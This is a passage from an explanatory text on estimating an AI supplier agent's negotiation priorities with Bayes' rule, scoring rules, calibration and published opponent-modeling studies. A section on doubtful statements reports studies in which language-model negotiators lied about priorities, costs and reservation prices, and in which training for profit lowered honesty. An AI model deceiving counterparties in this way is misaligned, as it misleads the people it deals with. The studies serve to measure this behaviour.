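| Fall in target per round | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Price is the most likely to be the heaviest issue in all nine cells, so that conclusion is fairly robust. However, its probability varies widely, from barely above one third to near certainty. In the bottom row, the most probable order also changes to price, warranty, delivery.

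The settings can affect what the buyer should ask for. At σ = 0.05 and a fall of 0.10 per round, the discount leaves the agent with 0.75 on average and the warranty with 0.78, so the warranty now looks like the easier request.

A sensitivity table takes only a few minutes in a spreadsheet, so it should be routine. The buyer should choose the range of settings before seeing the results, because it is tempting afterwards to drop settings that give inconvenient answers. The prior is also worth varying. The earlier market-based prior, which gave price a 50% chance of being heaviest, raises the central figure of 0.71 to 0.82, while switching to the softmax rule with β = 6 lowers it to 0.57. A fair summary would be: "Price is probably the agent's main concern. My best estimate is 0.71, but reasonable assumptions give anything from 0.36 to almost 1."

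A buyer who wants one figure can include σ in the hypotheses by listing each order three times, with σ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The buyer must then divide each score by the sum of the scores of all 27 packages, because that sum depends on σ and no longer cancels. If the three values of σ start out equally probable, the second and third offers change their probabilities to 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16, and the probability that price is heaviest becomes 0.80. But two offers are little evidence about how noisy an agent is, so this average over σ doesn't replace the table.

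### Scoring the probabilities

If the buyer later learns the agent's true weights, a scoring rule can measure how good the stated probabilities were. One such rule, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for the possibility that turned out to be true and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

Suppose price really was the heaviest issue. The buyer gave price 0.709, delivery 0.217 and warranty 0.074, so the score is

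((1 − 0.709)² + (0 − 0.217)² + (0 − 0.074)²) / 3 = 0.046

Some people add up the three squares without dividing by three, which gives 0.137, so it is important to use the same version throughout. A buyer who had given each issue a probability of one third would have scored 0.222 whatever the truth was. The table compares that buyer with the estimates for two values of σ:

| Estimate | Price is heaviest | Delivery is heaviest | Warranty is heaviest |
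|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.374 | 0.469 |
| σ = 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.625 | 0.646 |

The estimate with σ = 0.05 does slightly better if price has the largest weight and much worse if it does not. If the buyer faced many cases like this one, and delivery had the largest weight whenever price did not, price would need the largest weight in about 85% of them for σ = 0.05 to do better on average.

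The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the estimate gave to the truth, so lower is again better. If price is heaviest, the estimate with σ = 0.1 scores 0.34 and the one with σ = 0.05 scores 0.03. If warranty is heaviest, the scores are 2.6 and 7.9, respectively. If an estimate gives zero probability to something true, its score is infinite. This makes the score useful for detecting overconfidence, but a single extreme mistake can dominate the average.

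One good score proves little, because a reckless forecast can also turn out right. The buyer has to collect forecasts from many negotiations and check their *calibration*. Of the statements that the buyer gave a probability of about 0.7, roughly 70% should be true. With 100 such statements, the share would typically differ from 70% by about five percentage points by chance.

Credible intervals need a similar check, called *coverage*. The buyer's 90% intervals are too narrow if they contain the true weight in only 60% of negotiations, and may be wider than necessary if they contain it every time. For intervals from a short list, coverage should be compared with their actual probability, such as the 95% for price.

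### Simulated agents with known weights

Few buyers will ever see enough true weights to carry out these checks on real suppliers. They can simulate agents instead:

1. Draw a set of weights at random from the prior.
2. Generate three offers from those weights, using an assumed concession rate and σ.
3. Run the spreadsheet on the offers without using the true weights.
4. Record the Brier score, the logarithmic score and whether each interval contains the true weight.
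5. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the stated probabilities with the results.

The simulated agents should at first behave exactly as the spreadsheet assumes. Bayes' rule guarantees calibrated probabilities when the prior and likelihood are both correct, so any miscalibration beyond chance variation means there is a mistake in the formulas.

The more informative test is to change the agents but not the spreadsheet. The buyer could make them concede by 0.05 per round instead of 0.10, hold firm until just before the deadline, or choose their offers partly at random. Some agents should also have weights that are not on the list. If an agent's price weight is 0.6, every interval for price will miss it, because the largest weight on the list is 1/2. If many agents were like this, coverage would fall far below 90%, and the buyer would know to extend the list or use a grid.

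Simulation can show which mistakes would do the most damage, but the buyer needs some evidence from the actual negotiation to judge which of them the supplier's agent will cause.

### Predicting the next offer

The buyer can check the posterior against the agent's next offer, even if nobody ever reveals the true weights. Before the offer arrives, the buyer calculates the probability of each package under every hypothesis, then averages them across hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its current posterior probability. The buyer can then score this prediction against the actual offer.

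The third offer shows how this works. In the worked example, the column of products for that offer added up to 0.526. For a target of 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the scores of all 27 packages add up to 5.85 under every ranking. After two offers, the model therefore gave the third a probability of 0.526 / 5.85, or 0.090. Other models would have predicted it as follows:

| Model | Probability of the third offer |
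|---|---|
| Target utility, σ = 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Target utility, σ = 0.1 | 0.090 |
| Target utility, σ = 0.2 | 0.070 |
| Softmax, β = 6 | 0.042 |
| All 27 packages equally likely | 0.037 |

The target model with σ = 0.1 predicted the offer about twice as well as softmax, which did little better than a random guess. This is some evidence for a steady concession, and so for trusting the 0.71 more than the 0.57. But the comparison is fair only if the buyer chose the concession rate before seeing the offer. The three values of σ are too close to tell apart from one offer.

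Checking which packages the model rated most probable can also expose a flaw. For the third offer, these were ($10,000, 60 days, one-year warranty) and ($9,000, 90 days, one-year warranty), each with a probability of 0.137. To offer either one, the agent would have had to withdraw the longer warranty it had just offered. If the buyer thinks agents seldom do that, the model should exclude such packages or make them less probable.

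A prediction can test the model without revealing much about the weights. For example, the buyer could forecast whether the fourth offer will keep the price at $10,000. With a target of 0.7 and σ = 0.1, the probability is 0.53. It would be 0.46 if the buyer still considered all six orders equally likely. The fourth offer alone will hardly distinguish between these two forecasts, so the buyer should keep a running total of the logarithmic scores and compare it with the total for a simple baseline, such as equal probabilities. If the model keeps doing worse than the baseline, something in it is wrong, and the agent may not be following a stable utility function.

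### Good deals as evidence of good estimates

Researchers have often judged these methods by the deals they produced, without comparing the estimated preferences with the true ones. For example, in the service negotiation from Hindriks and Tykhonov's 2008 experiments, the learning dealer scored 0.83, compared with 0.64 for a simple conceding strategy called ABMP, but the higher score doesn't show that the learned profile was accurate.

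A third strategy, Trade-Off, used public knowledge of the domain to make offers similar to the opponent's. It assumed that all the issues had equal weights instead of learning them, and still got 0.78 for the dealer and 0.77 for the opponent. Much of the learning agent's advantage over ABMP may therefore have come from choosing packages sensibly, and only a small part from its estimates of the weights.

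Hindriks and Tykhonov later made this criticism of the field themselves in *Towards a quality assessment method for learning preference profiles in negotiation* (2010). They argued that the utility of the final deal does not show how the domain, the preferences or the opponent's strategy affects the quality of the learned model, and proposed comparing the learned profile directly with the true one.

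### Measuring accuracy directly

*Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies* (Tykhonov, 2010) describes two such measures. The *ranking distance* is the share of pairs of packages that the estimate orders differently from the true utility function. The *Pearson correlation*, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the estimated and true utilities follow a straight line.

A correlation between estimated and true utilities is meaningful only in comparison with its value before learning. Suppose the supplier's agent really has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Over the 27 packages, utilities calculated from the buyer's average weights of 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25 have a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. But equal weights would already have given 0.85, because the buyer knew which options the agent preferred on each issue. If the true weights were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, equal weights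 would still give 0.85 but the buyer's estimate would give only 0.71, so learning from the offers would have made the estimate worse.

Tykhonov also applied the correlation to the weights themselves, where it can be high even when their sizes are wrong. The buyer's three average weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although the price weight is 0.16 too low.

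In Tykhonov's tests, simulated opponents negotiated over 4, 6, 8 or 10 issues with ten options each. The weights they gave the issues fell either in equal steps, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, or more steeply, such as 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. Some opponents had simple preferences over the options and others had random ones. The program measured its accuracy after every round, for up to ten rounds. Ten rounds is far closer to the length of a negotiation with a person than the thousands that programs can exchange.

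The ranking distance started at 0.5, the value for guessing, and fell substantially. Accuracy was best against opponents that conceded at a constant rate, as the learning method assumed. ABMP concedes quickly at first and then more slowly, and against it the error rose again towards the end as the differences between the assumed and actual concessions accumulated. The program still learned something, though more slowly, from an opponent that chose at random among packages worth at least 0.6 to itself. Accuracy was lower with more issues, and updating the weights and shapes separately made little difference to accuracy with four and six issues.

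Better information also went together with better offers. Tykhonov calculated how much more utility each proposal could have given the opponent at no cost to the proposer:

| Issues | Full list of hypotheses | Separate lists | Trade-Off | ABMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 8 | not run | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 | not run | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

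*Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents* (Baarslag, 2016) reports a larger comparison of methods, most of them from entrants to the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Each method processed the same 1,395 recorded sequences of up to 5,000 offers, taken from 45 scenarios with 180 to 188,160 possible packages each. The simulated opponents never accepted an offer or reacted to the other side, so differences in accuracy could come only from the methods.

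Many of the methods became less accurate as the number of offers grew. The frequency-counting methods treated late concessions like early offers, so they overestimated how much the opponent liked the packages it offered late. The Bayesian methods assumed a concession pattern that fitted less well over time. When Baarslag gave them the opponent's true concessions, their accuracy rose steadily, which suggests that the concession model was their main weakness.

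The most accurate method on average counted how often each option appeared, used only the first 100 distinct offers and assumed equal weights for all issues. It beat even the Bayesian methods that were given the true concessions. But it did badly against opponents that revealed their favorite packages late. Its success is a good reason to give early offers more influence, but not to assume equal weights, because the buyer needs the differences between the weights to decide which trades to propose.

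Each of these tests assesses a single estimated utility function, not the probabilities behind it. An estimate of 0.44 for the price weight would get the same result whether its standard deviation was 0.01 or 0.1. The studies therefore show that offers can reveal preferences, but not that a stated probability such as 0.71 is calibrated.

### Do better estimates bring better deals?

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, measured the value of the estimates by combining different learning methods with the same bidding strategies. They ran 17,920 negotiations in seven scenarios, against both cooperative and competitive opponents. In one set, the agents had three minutes. In the other, they had a limited number of rounds but unlimited time to compute. The average utilities were:

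| What the agent knew about the opponent | Three-minute limit | Unlimited computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Hindriks and Tykhonov's separate lists | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |
| Best learned estimate | 0.7260 | 0.7199 |
| True utility function | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |

Under the time limit, knowing the opponent's utility function helped by only 0.016. The best learned estimate, which came from counting frequencies, achieved about 84% of that gain. The separate lists did worse than no estimate under the time limit, partly because the calculations took so long that the agent exchanged about a third fewer offers. With unlimited computing time, the lists helped.

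The gain from perfect knowledge was largest in the travel scenario, at 0.041, with 188,160 possible packages. It was only about 0.001 in the three smallest scenarios, which had between 27 and 384 packages. The machine negotiation also has 27 packages, so the buyer might gain little from using Bayes' rule.

That conclusion would be wrong for a person. With a three-minute limit, the programs averaged about 7,000 rounds per negotiation, enough to try every package in a small scenario many times. Even without an estimate, their agreements were very close to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing. A human buyer may make only five proposals before the supplier's agent stops negotiating or runs out of time, so choosing the right ones matters much more.

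## Adding evidence from what the agent says

AI negotiators usually send a few sentences with each offer. With its third offer ($10,000, 60 days and two years), the supplier's agent might write, "We can't go below 60 days, because delivery matters most to us." But the agent has already conceded on delivery and hasn't moved on price, which suggests that price matters more to it. The buyer has to decide how much the agent's statement should change the estimate.

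The buyer can apply Bayes' rule to a sentence as it does to an offer, by asking how probable the sentence would be under each hypothesis. But nobody can list everything the agent might have written, so the buyer can't calculate that probability for the exact words. The usual solution is to reduce the sentence to a simple claim before applying the rule.

### From a sentence to a likelihood

Konishi and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4.1, to extract claims from the conversation. Each claim has a target, which is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options, and a stance, which is usually "prefer" or "oppose". The sentence above becomes a claim that the agent prefers delivery.

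Luce's rule then gives the claim a probability, which is the weight of the named issue divided by the sum of all the weights. The weights sum to 1, so the probability is just the weight on delivery. The buyer multiplies it by the probability that the order already has from the offers:

| Order of importance | After three offers | Probability of the claim | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
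| Price, delivery, warranty | 0.391 | 1/3 | 0.130 | 0.426 |
| Price, warranty, delivery | 0.318 | 1/6 | 0.053 | 0.173 |
| Delivery, price, warranty | 0.182 | 1/2 | 0.091 | 0.297 |
| Delivery, warranty, price | 0.034 | 1/2 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| Warranty, price, delivery | 0.060 | 1/6 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Warranty, delivery, price | 0.014 | 1/3 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.306 | 1 |

The probability that delivery is the heaviest issue rises from 0.22 to 0.35, and the probability for price falls from 0.71 to 0.60.

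The sentence has a fairly small effect because the rule assumes a vague speaker. Even an agent that cares most about delivery would name it only half the time, so the claim can favor one order over another by at most three to one. That limit suits a remark such as "delivery is important to us" but seems too weak for "delivery matters most", which is true in only two of the six rows.

*QuickLAP* (2025) is a method for semi-autonomous machines that people correct both physically and in words. One language model identifies which features a sentence is about, and another estimates how the person's preferences differ from the current estimate. The method treats the result as a noisy measurement of the true preferences and combines it with the physical corrections in one Bayesian update.

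The buyer could do something similar. Suppose a language model estimates from the agent's sentence that delivery has a weight of about 0.5, and the buyer thinks such estimates are typically off by 0.15. A bell curve then assigns likelihoods of 1, 0.54 and 0.08 to delivery weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The probability that delivery is heaviest rises to 0.46, close behind price at 0.51. A milder sentence would produce a lower estimate and have less effect. However, the buyer has to guess the typical error.

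### How much messages helped in one test

Konishi and colleagues tested their method in the six-party negotiation over a sports facility, with 500 runs per method. The table shows the results when every agent estimated the others' preferences. The errors are for the estimates made by the agent that led the talks.

| Method | All six parties agreed | At least five agreed, including both veto holders | Mean squared error |
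|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | |
| Offers alone | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Offers and messages | 62% | 89% | 159 |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the options' estimated and true scores, which ran from 0 to 60 points. Taking square roots shows that adding messages reduced the typical error by about one point, from 13.7 with offers alone to 12.6. The gain in full agreement, six percentage points, is also modest. With 500 runs per method, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three percentage points.

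Agents did better on some measures when they used offers alone. They more often reached agreement among at least five parties, and someone proposed a workable deal in 99% of runs, compared with 98% when the agents also used messages. They also estimated the mayor's preferences more accurately, with an error of 112 compared with 159.

Messages helped most with the environmental league, where they cut the error from 324 to 201. The direct guess had an even lower error, 129. The league cares about only two of the five issues. If the weights follow Hindriks and Tykhonov's ranking formula, the two heaviest issues get 1/3 and 4/15, which leaves 40% of the total weight for issues that are worth nothing to the league. No hypothesis with these weights fits the league well, but a language model that guesses the scores directly can give an issue zero.

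The settings may also have favored messages. Konishi and colleagues set σ, the typical gap between an offer and the agent's target utility, at 1.0. If utility runs from 0 to 1, an offer that misses the target by 0.3 is only about 4% less likely than one that hits it, so the offers would change the probabilities slowly. With a smaller σ, the messages might have added less.

The direct guess was nearly as accurate as the combined method, yet full agreement was less common with it than with no estimates at all. Other studies also find that a more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily produce a better deal. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models that were better at inferring the other side's preferences did not negotiate noticeably better, but those that were better at predicting its next action did. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar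 and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did not reliably gain an advantage from knowing the other side's priorities.

Konishi and colleagues also assume that statements are broadly truthful. This is more plausible when six parties are looking for a deal they can all accept than when a supplier is trying to avoid lowering its price.

### Scoring the whole conversation

The buyer can also ask a language model how well the whole conversation fits each hypothesis, instead of extracting separate claims. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) tested this on 150 negotiations in which people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranked the three items, so there were six possible orders, as with the machine.

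Their "Bayesian teacher" uses an adapted Llama model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model scores the conversation so far against each order, and a separate program converts the scores into probabilities. Cui and Lin then trained a second model of the same size, the "student", to write out the teacher's probabilities itself. The table gives the average Brier scores over 1,054 turns, where lower is better:

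| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian teacher | 0.085 |
| Trained student | 0.114 |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.139 |
| Eight-billion-parameter model asked directly | 0.163 |
| One utterance at a time, best setting | 0.176 |
| Prompted model with 70 billion parameters | 0.194 |

A much larger model therefore did worse than assigning equal probabilities. Part of the reason may be how Cui and Lin obtained its probabilities. They asked the model for an order five times and used each order's share of the answers as its probability. If all five answers give the same wrong order, the Brier score is 0.333. A model whose five answers always agreed would have to be right 58% of the time to match equal probabilities.

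Scoring one utterance at a time also did worse than giving every preference order equal probability, at every setting Cui and Lin tried. The order it rated most probable was correct 13% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice. One problem is that a short utterance often makes no sense alone. "Yes, I could live with that" is informative only if the model knows what the other person had just proposed.

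Small errors also build up. If each utterance makes the model rate a wrong order 1.5 times as probable as it should, the error grows to a factor of 58 after ten utterances. Cui and Lin found that the estimates got worse as the conversation went on. Flattening the scores helped only by bringing the probabilities closer to equal.

A buyer can avoid both problems by scoring the whole conversation. But after each new message, the buyer should apply the new score to the original prior, because using the previous posterior would count the earlier messages again.

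The negotiators in this test were people, and nobody has yet shown that the method would score as well with AI counterparts. People who want firewood may say that they get cold at night, but an AI agent may give a polished reason for every request, even on issues that don't matter to it. The method also did better than equal probabilities on a second collection of human negotiations, about books, hats and balls.

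### What a language model's confidence is worth

Cui and Lin's student model was far too overconfident. It gave its most probable preference order an average probability of 0.725, but that order was correct only 52% of the time.

Suppose a counter-offer would gain the buyer $500 if the model's top order is right and cost $1,000 if it is wrong. The counter-offer has an expected gain of $88 if the probability that the order is right is 0.725, but an expected loss of $223 if that probability is 0.518.

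The student's estimates are still useful, because their Brier score is better than that of equal probabilities. A simple correction is to take a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.63 on the student's estimate and 0.37 on 1/6. This lowers the average confidence to 0.52. The right weights will differ for other models and other kinds of negotiation, so the buyer would need past cases with known answers to find them.

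Correcting the average doesn't show which individual estimates to trust. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 five-issue negotiations between AI agents over job offers and supplier contracts. A language model read each transcript and estimated one side's preferences, which the experimenters knew. When it read as the other negotiator, it identified the most important issue 51% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. Its estimates of the reservation value were off by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale.

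Across all readings, the model identified the top issue correctly about 54% of the time, and its average confidence was 0.53, so it was well calibrated on average. However, its confidence averaged 0.537 when it was right and 0.520 when it was wrong, so a user could hardly have used it to tell good estimates from bad ones.

The reading model's own payoffs also influenced its answers. Li and colleagues gave the model the same transcripts but varied its payoff table. It identified the other side's top issue 67% of the time when its table matched the other side's true weights, and 52% of the time when its table reversed those weights. The model apparently assumed that the other side's priorities matched its own. Rewriting the messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only five percentage points.

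A buyer who asks a language model to interpret the supplier's messages should therefore leave the buyer's own priorities out of the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest making the reader's stake less prominent but did not test whether this helps, and their results come from a single reader model.

Poor arithmetic is a smaller problem than it was. The small models that recommended flights needed special training to follow Bayes' rule, and the choice of training examples mattered. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 9B picked the right flight 76% of the time after training on an exact Bayesian program's guesses, but only 61% after training on the correct answers. Similarly, a model that Cui and Lin trained on the true orders often found the right one but still had a Brier score of 0.163.

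Newer models can often do the calculation without special training. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave language models a prior, the likelihoods and up to six experimental results about fictional proteins. The models' posteriors were far from the correct ones without step-by-step reasoning, but recent models came very close when they used it. When the problem required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output, but it solved the problem well once it could run code.

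Those tests supplied all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. In a negotiation, the hard part is judging how probable a sentence is under each hypothesis, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that models are still weak at this. Asking for all six likelihoods in one conversation also helps. Filbry and colleagues found that answers to related questions asked in separate conversations usually contradicted one another in more than half of the cases.

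### When a message repeats an offer

Multiplying the likelihoods of an offer and a message assumes that they are separate pieces of evidence once the agent's preferences are known. Often they are not. The exact formula is

P(offer, message | H) = P(offer | H) × P(message | offer, H)

The second factor is the probability of the message given the offer that came with it. Suppose the agent sent its second offer with the sentence "We can add a second year of warranty if we keep the price and delivery time." This sentence only describes the offer, and the agent could have written it whatever its weights were. The second factor is then about the same in every row and cancels.

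A program that ignores this might extract two claims, that price matters and that delivery matters, and multiply the probabilities by both weights. The probability that warranty is the heaviest issue would then fall from 0.15 to 0.07, even though the buyer had learned nothing new.

Konishi and colleagues risk counting evidence from the offers twice. They give the language model the rules and the chat history, and ask it to consider the flow of proposed deals. The model must return at least one claim for every agent and may infer preferences that the agent never mentioned. Some of these claims probably repeat evidence that the program has already taken from the offers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from what the agents wrote.

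The buyer can ask the language model to quote the sentence behind each claim, then drop any claim that someone could have made from the offer alone. If a score covers the whole conversation, including the offers, the buyer should either use it instead of the offer likelihoods or remove the offers from the text before scoring.

Repeated claims cause the same problem. A language-model agent has its earlier messages in its input and may repeat a line about delivery in every round. If the buyer applied Luce's rule to five such messages, the probability that delivery is heaviest would rise from 0.22 to 0.80. Counting the claim once is better, unless the agent repeats it in answer to a question that gave it a real reason to say something else.

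When a message only partly overlaps with an offer, the buyer can raise the message's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a claim that favored one order over another by three to one would favor it by only 1.7 to one.

### Discounting doubtful statements

Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a *reliability parameter* in future work, which would reduce the influence of statements that don't fit the agent's offers. A simple version, for a claim about which of the three issues matters most, is

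P(claim | H) = r × P(claim | H, honest) + (1 − r) × 1/3

With probability r the agent answers honestly, and otherwise it names an issue at random. At r = 0 the claim has no effect.

The formula works with Luce's rule or with a literal reading, in which an honest agent always names its heaviest issue. The table shows what happens when the agent says that delivery matters most:

| How the buyer treats the claim | Price is heaviest | Delivery is heaviest | Warranty is heaviest |
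|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Luce's rule, r = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Luce's rule, r = 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Literal reading, r = 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Literal reading, r = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Literal reading, r = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Under the literal reading, delivery overtakes price when r is above about 0.43, so one sentence can outweigh three offers if the buyer considers the agent even moderately reliable.

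Measured rates of lying give a rough idea of r. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate in business-school exercises and used another language model to identify lies. Among the models they highlight, the rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. If those rates applied to the claim about delivery, r would be about 0.83 for Grok 4 and 0.40 for Gemini 3 Pro. The buyer would believe Grok 4, but with Gemini 3 Pro would still think price slightly more likely.

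These rates cover many kinds of statement, so the rate for claims about priorities may be different. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% with several issues and 50% with price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with only a price to discuss relies more on claims the other side can't check, such as those about costs, urgency and other quotes.

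Statements about the lowest acceptable price deserve the least trust. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five language models bargained over groceries and other cheap goods. One of the five, GPT-5.2, also rated each negotiator's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie and 1 meant a misleading statement that was technically true. When each side knew only its own limit, sellers averaged between 0.96 and 1.35. In one example from another condition, a seller with a minimum of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

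If the supplier's agent says it can't go below $9,500, that figure may be useful as an upper bound on its reservation value, since a seller has little reason to name a minimum below its real one. The buyer should not take the figure as the reservation value itself.

The agent's training may also matter. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to earn more from its deals, its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 points. A buyer facing an agent tuned for bargaining should probably start with a lower r.

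The formula assumes that unreliable answers are random. An agent that deliberately exaggerates its interest in one issue would bias the estimate toward that issue, and lowering r would reduce the bias but not remove it.

Without a good estimate of r, the buyer can add several values of r to the list of hypotheses and use the offers to help choose among them. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the buyer reads the claim literally. Because the claim conflicts with what the offers suggest, the probability that r is 0.8 falls from 0.50 to 0.44. The estimate for delivery is the same as with r = 0.5, but the buyer will give the agent's next claim slightly less weight. The probability that r is 0.8 will fall further if the agent keeps the price at $10,000 in later offers and concedes more on delivery, but will rise if the agent instead cuts its price to keep the 60 days.

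## When different preferences explain the same offers

The buyer estimates a 0.71 probability that the agent gives price the most weight, assuming that the agent's target utility falls by 0.1 per round. If the buyer instead assumes that it falls by 0.2 per round, the same three offers give a probability of 0.14.

| Order of importance | Posterior if target falls by 0.1 | Posterior if target falls by 0.2 |
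|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, warranty | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Price, warranty, delivery | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Delivery, price, warranty | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Delivery, warranty, price | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Warranty, price, delivery | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warranty, delivery, price | 0.01 | 0.26 |

By the third round the agent had moved halfway on warranty and on delivery, and not at all on price. If it meant to give up only 0.2 of its utility by then, most of the weight in its preferences must be on price. If it meant to give up 0.4, the same two moves must account for twice the loss, so most of the weight must be on delivery and warranty.

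Without noise, the buyer could solve for the weights exactly. Suppose the target falls by r per round. The second offer must then be worth 1 − r, so half the warranty weight equals r. The third must be worth 1 − 2r, so half the delivery weight equals r too. That gives delivery and warranty a weight of 2r each and leaves 1 − 4r for price:

| Fall in target per round | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
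|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every row fits all three offers perfectly, and two more offers of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the rows. If the agent moved to a three-year warranty in the fourth round and 30-day delivery in the fifth, each step would again lower the offer's value to the agent by exactly r, whatever r is. The rows start to predict different offers only when the agent has nothing left to concede except price.

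A record of many negotiations could separate them sooner. In the second round, the agent in the last row would find cutting the price to $8,000 and adding a year of warranty equally good, while the agent in the second row would never make that price cut. If the agent in the last row chose at random among equally good packages, it would offer the price cut in a third of second rounds, but a single negotiation has only one second round and might not show it.

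The buyer can include both rates in the list, each with a prior probability of one half. The buyer must then divide the scores by their sum over the 27 packages, because more packages lie near a target of 0.6 than near one of 0.8 or 0.9. The slower rate then has a probability of 0.58, and the probability that price is heaviest is 0.47, compared with 0.37 without the division. The offers provide little evidence for one rate over the other, so the result is close to an average of 0.71 and 0.14, the probabilities that price is heaviest under each rate alone.

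Sometimes the buyer can act without knowing which preferences the agent has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take under each explanation that fits its behavior, instead of trying to single one out. The buyer can compare the two earlier requests in the same way. A $1,000 discount from the opening offer leaves the agent with an expected utility of 0.78 at the slower rate and 0.87 at the faster one. A three-year warranty leaves it with 0.75 at the slower rate and 0.62 at the faster one. A buyer who likes both requests equally should ask for the discount in either case, even though the two rates imply different top priorities for the agent.

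### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, infers what an agent wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this basic problem can't be solved without outside assumptions. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, the rule that turns those wants into actions. In a negotiation, the weights and option values belong to the reward function, and the concession rate belongs to the planner.

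Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always behaves in the observed way. The supplier's agent might therefore have no preferences and simply follow a script containing these three offers.

It might also want the opposite of what it seems to want. Under the softmax rule, a package's probability is proportional to exp(βU), and

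exp(βU) = exp((−β)(−U))

An agent with utility −U that reliably picks packages that are bad for itself makes every offer with the same probability as an agent with utility U that picks good ones, so the two can't be told apart by their offers, however many are observed.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, and the empty explanations, such as the script, are among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanations people would find sensible are more complicated than these. Ruling out the bad explanations requires a *normative assumption*, a belief about what counts as a reasonable goal or a roughly rational way to pursue it, which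 can't come from observation alone.

The paper is about inferring human preferences, where such assumptions are hard to write down. A buyer can make some of them more easily. Suppliers like money, so the buyer can safely dismiss the possibility that a supplier's agent secretly wants a low price and bargains against itself. But no similar assumption can establish whether the agent concedes 0.1 or 0.2 per round. Both are ordinary ways to bargain, so the concession rate is a more serious problem in practice than the stranger possibilities in the theorem.

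### Which wrong assumptions do the most damage

Suppose the buyer does commit to a rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what unlimited data would then reveal, and how wrong the rule can be before the answer goes wrong too. Their main results for two common rules are:

| Rule the observer assumes | What unlimited data reveal if the rule is right | Errors in the rule that still leave this answer right |
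|---|---|---|
| The agent always takes a best action | Which actions are best | None |
| Softmax | The agent's full order of preference | A wrong β only |

An agent that proposed only its favorite package would offer $10,000, 90 days and one year every time, and the buyer would never learn how it ranked the other 26 packages. The buyer can learn more from an agent that chooses by softmax, because its less frequent offers also give information about its preferences.

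The earlier example of 1,000 softmax offers illustrates this tolerance for a wrong β. The frequencies there gave β times each weight as 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5. A buyer who wrongly took β to be 10 would estimate the weights as 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Those don't sum to 1, but they are in the right order and proportions.

If the buyer wants to know only the agent's favorite package, the softmax model can work even when the agent doesn't follow a softmax rule. The agent's rule only has to give every option some chance and the best option the highest chance. An agent that concedes violates even this condition, because after the first round its favorite package is no longer its most likely offer.

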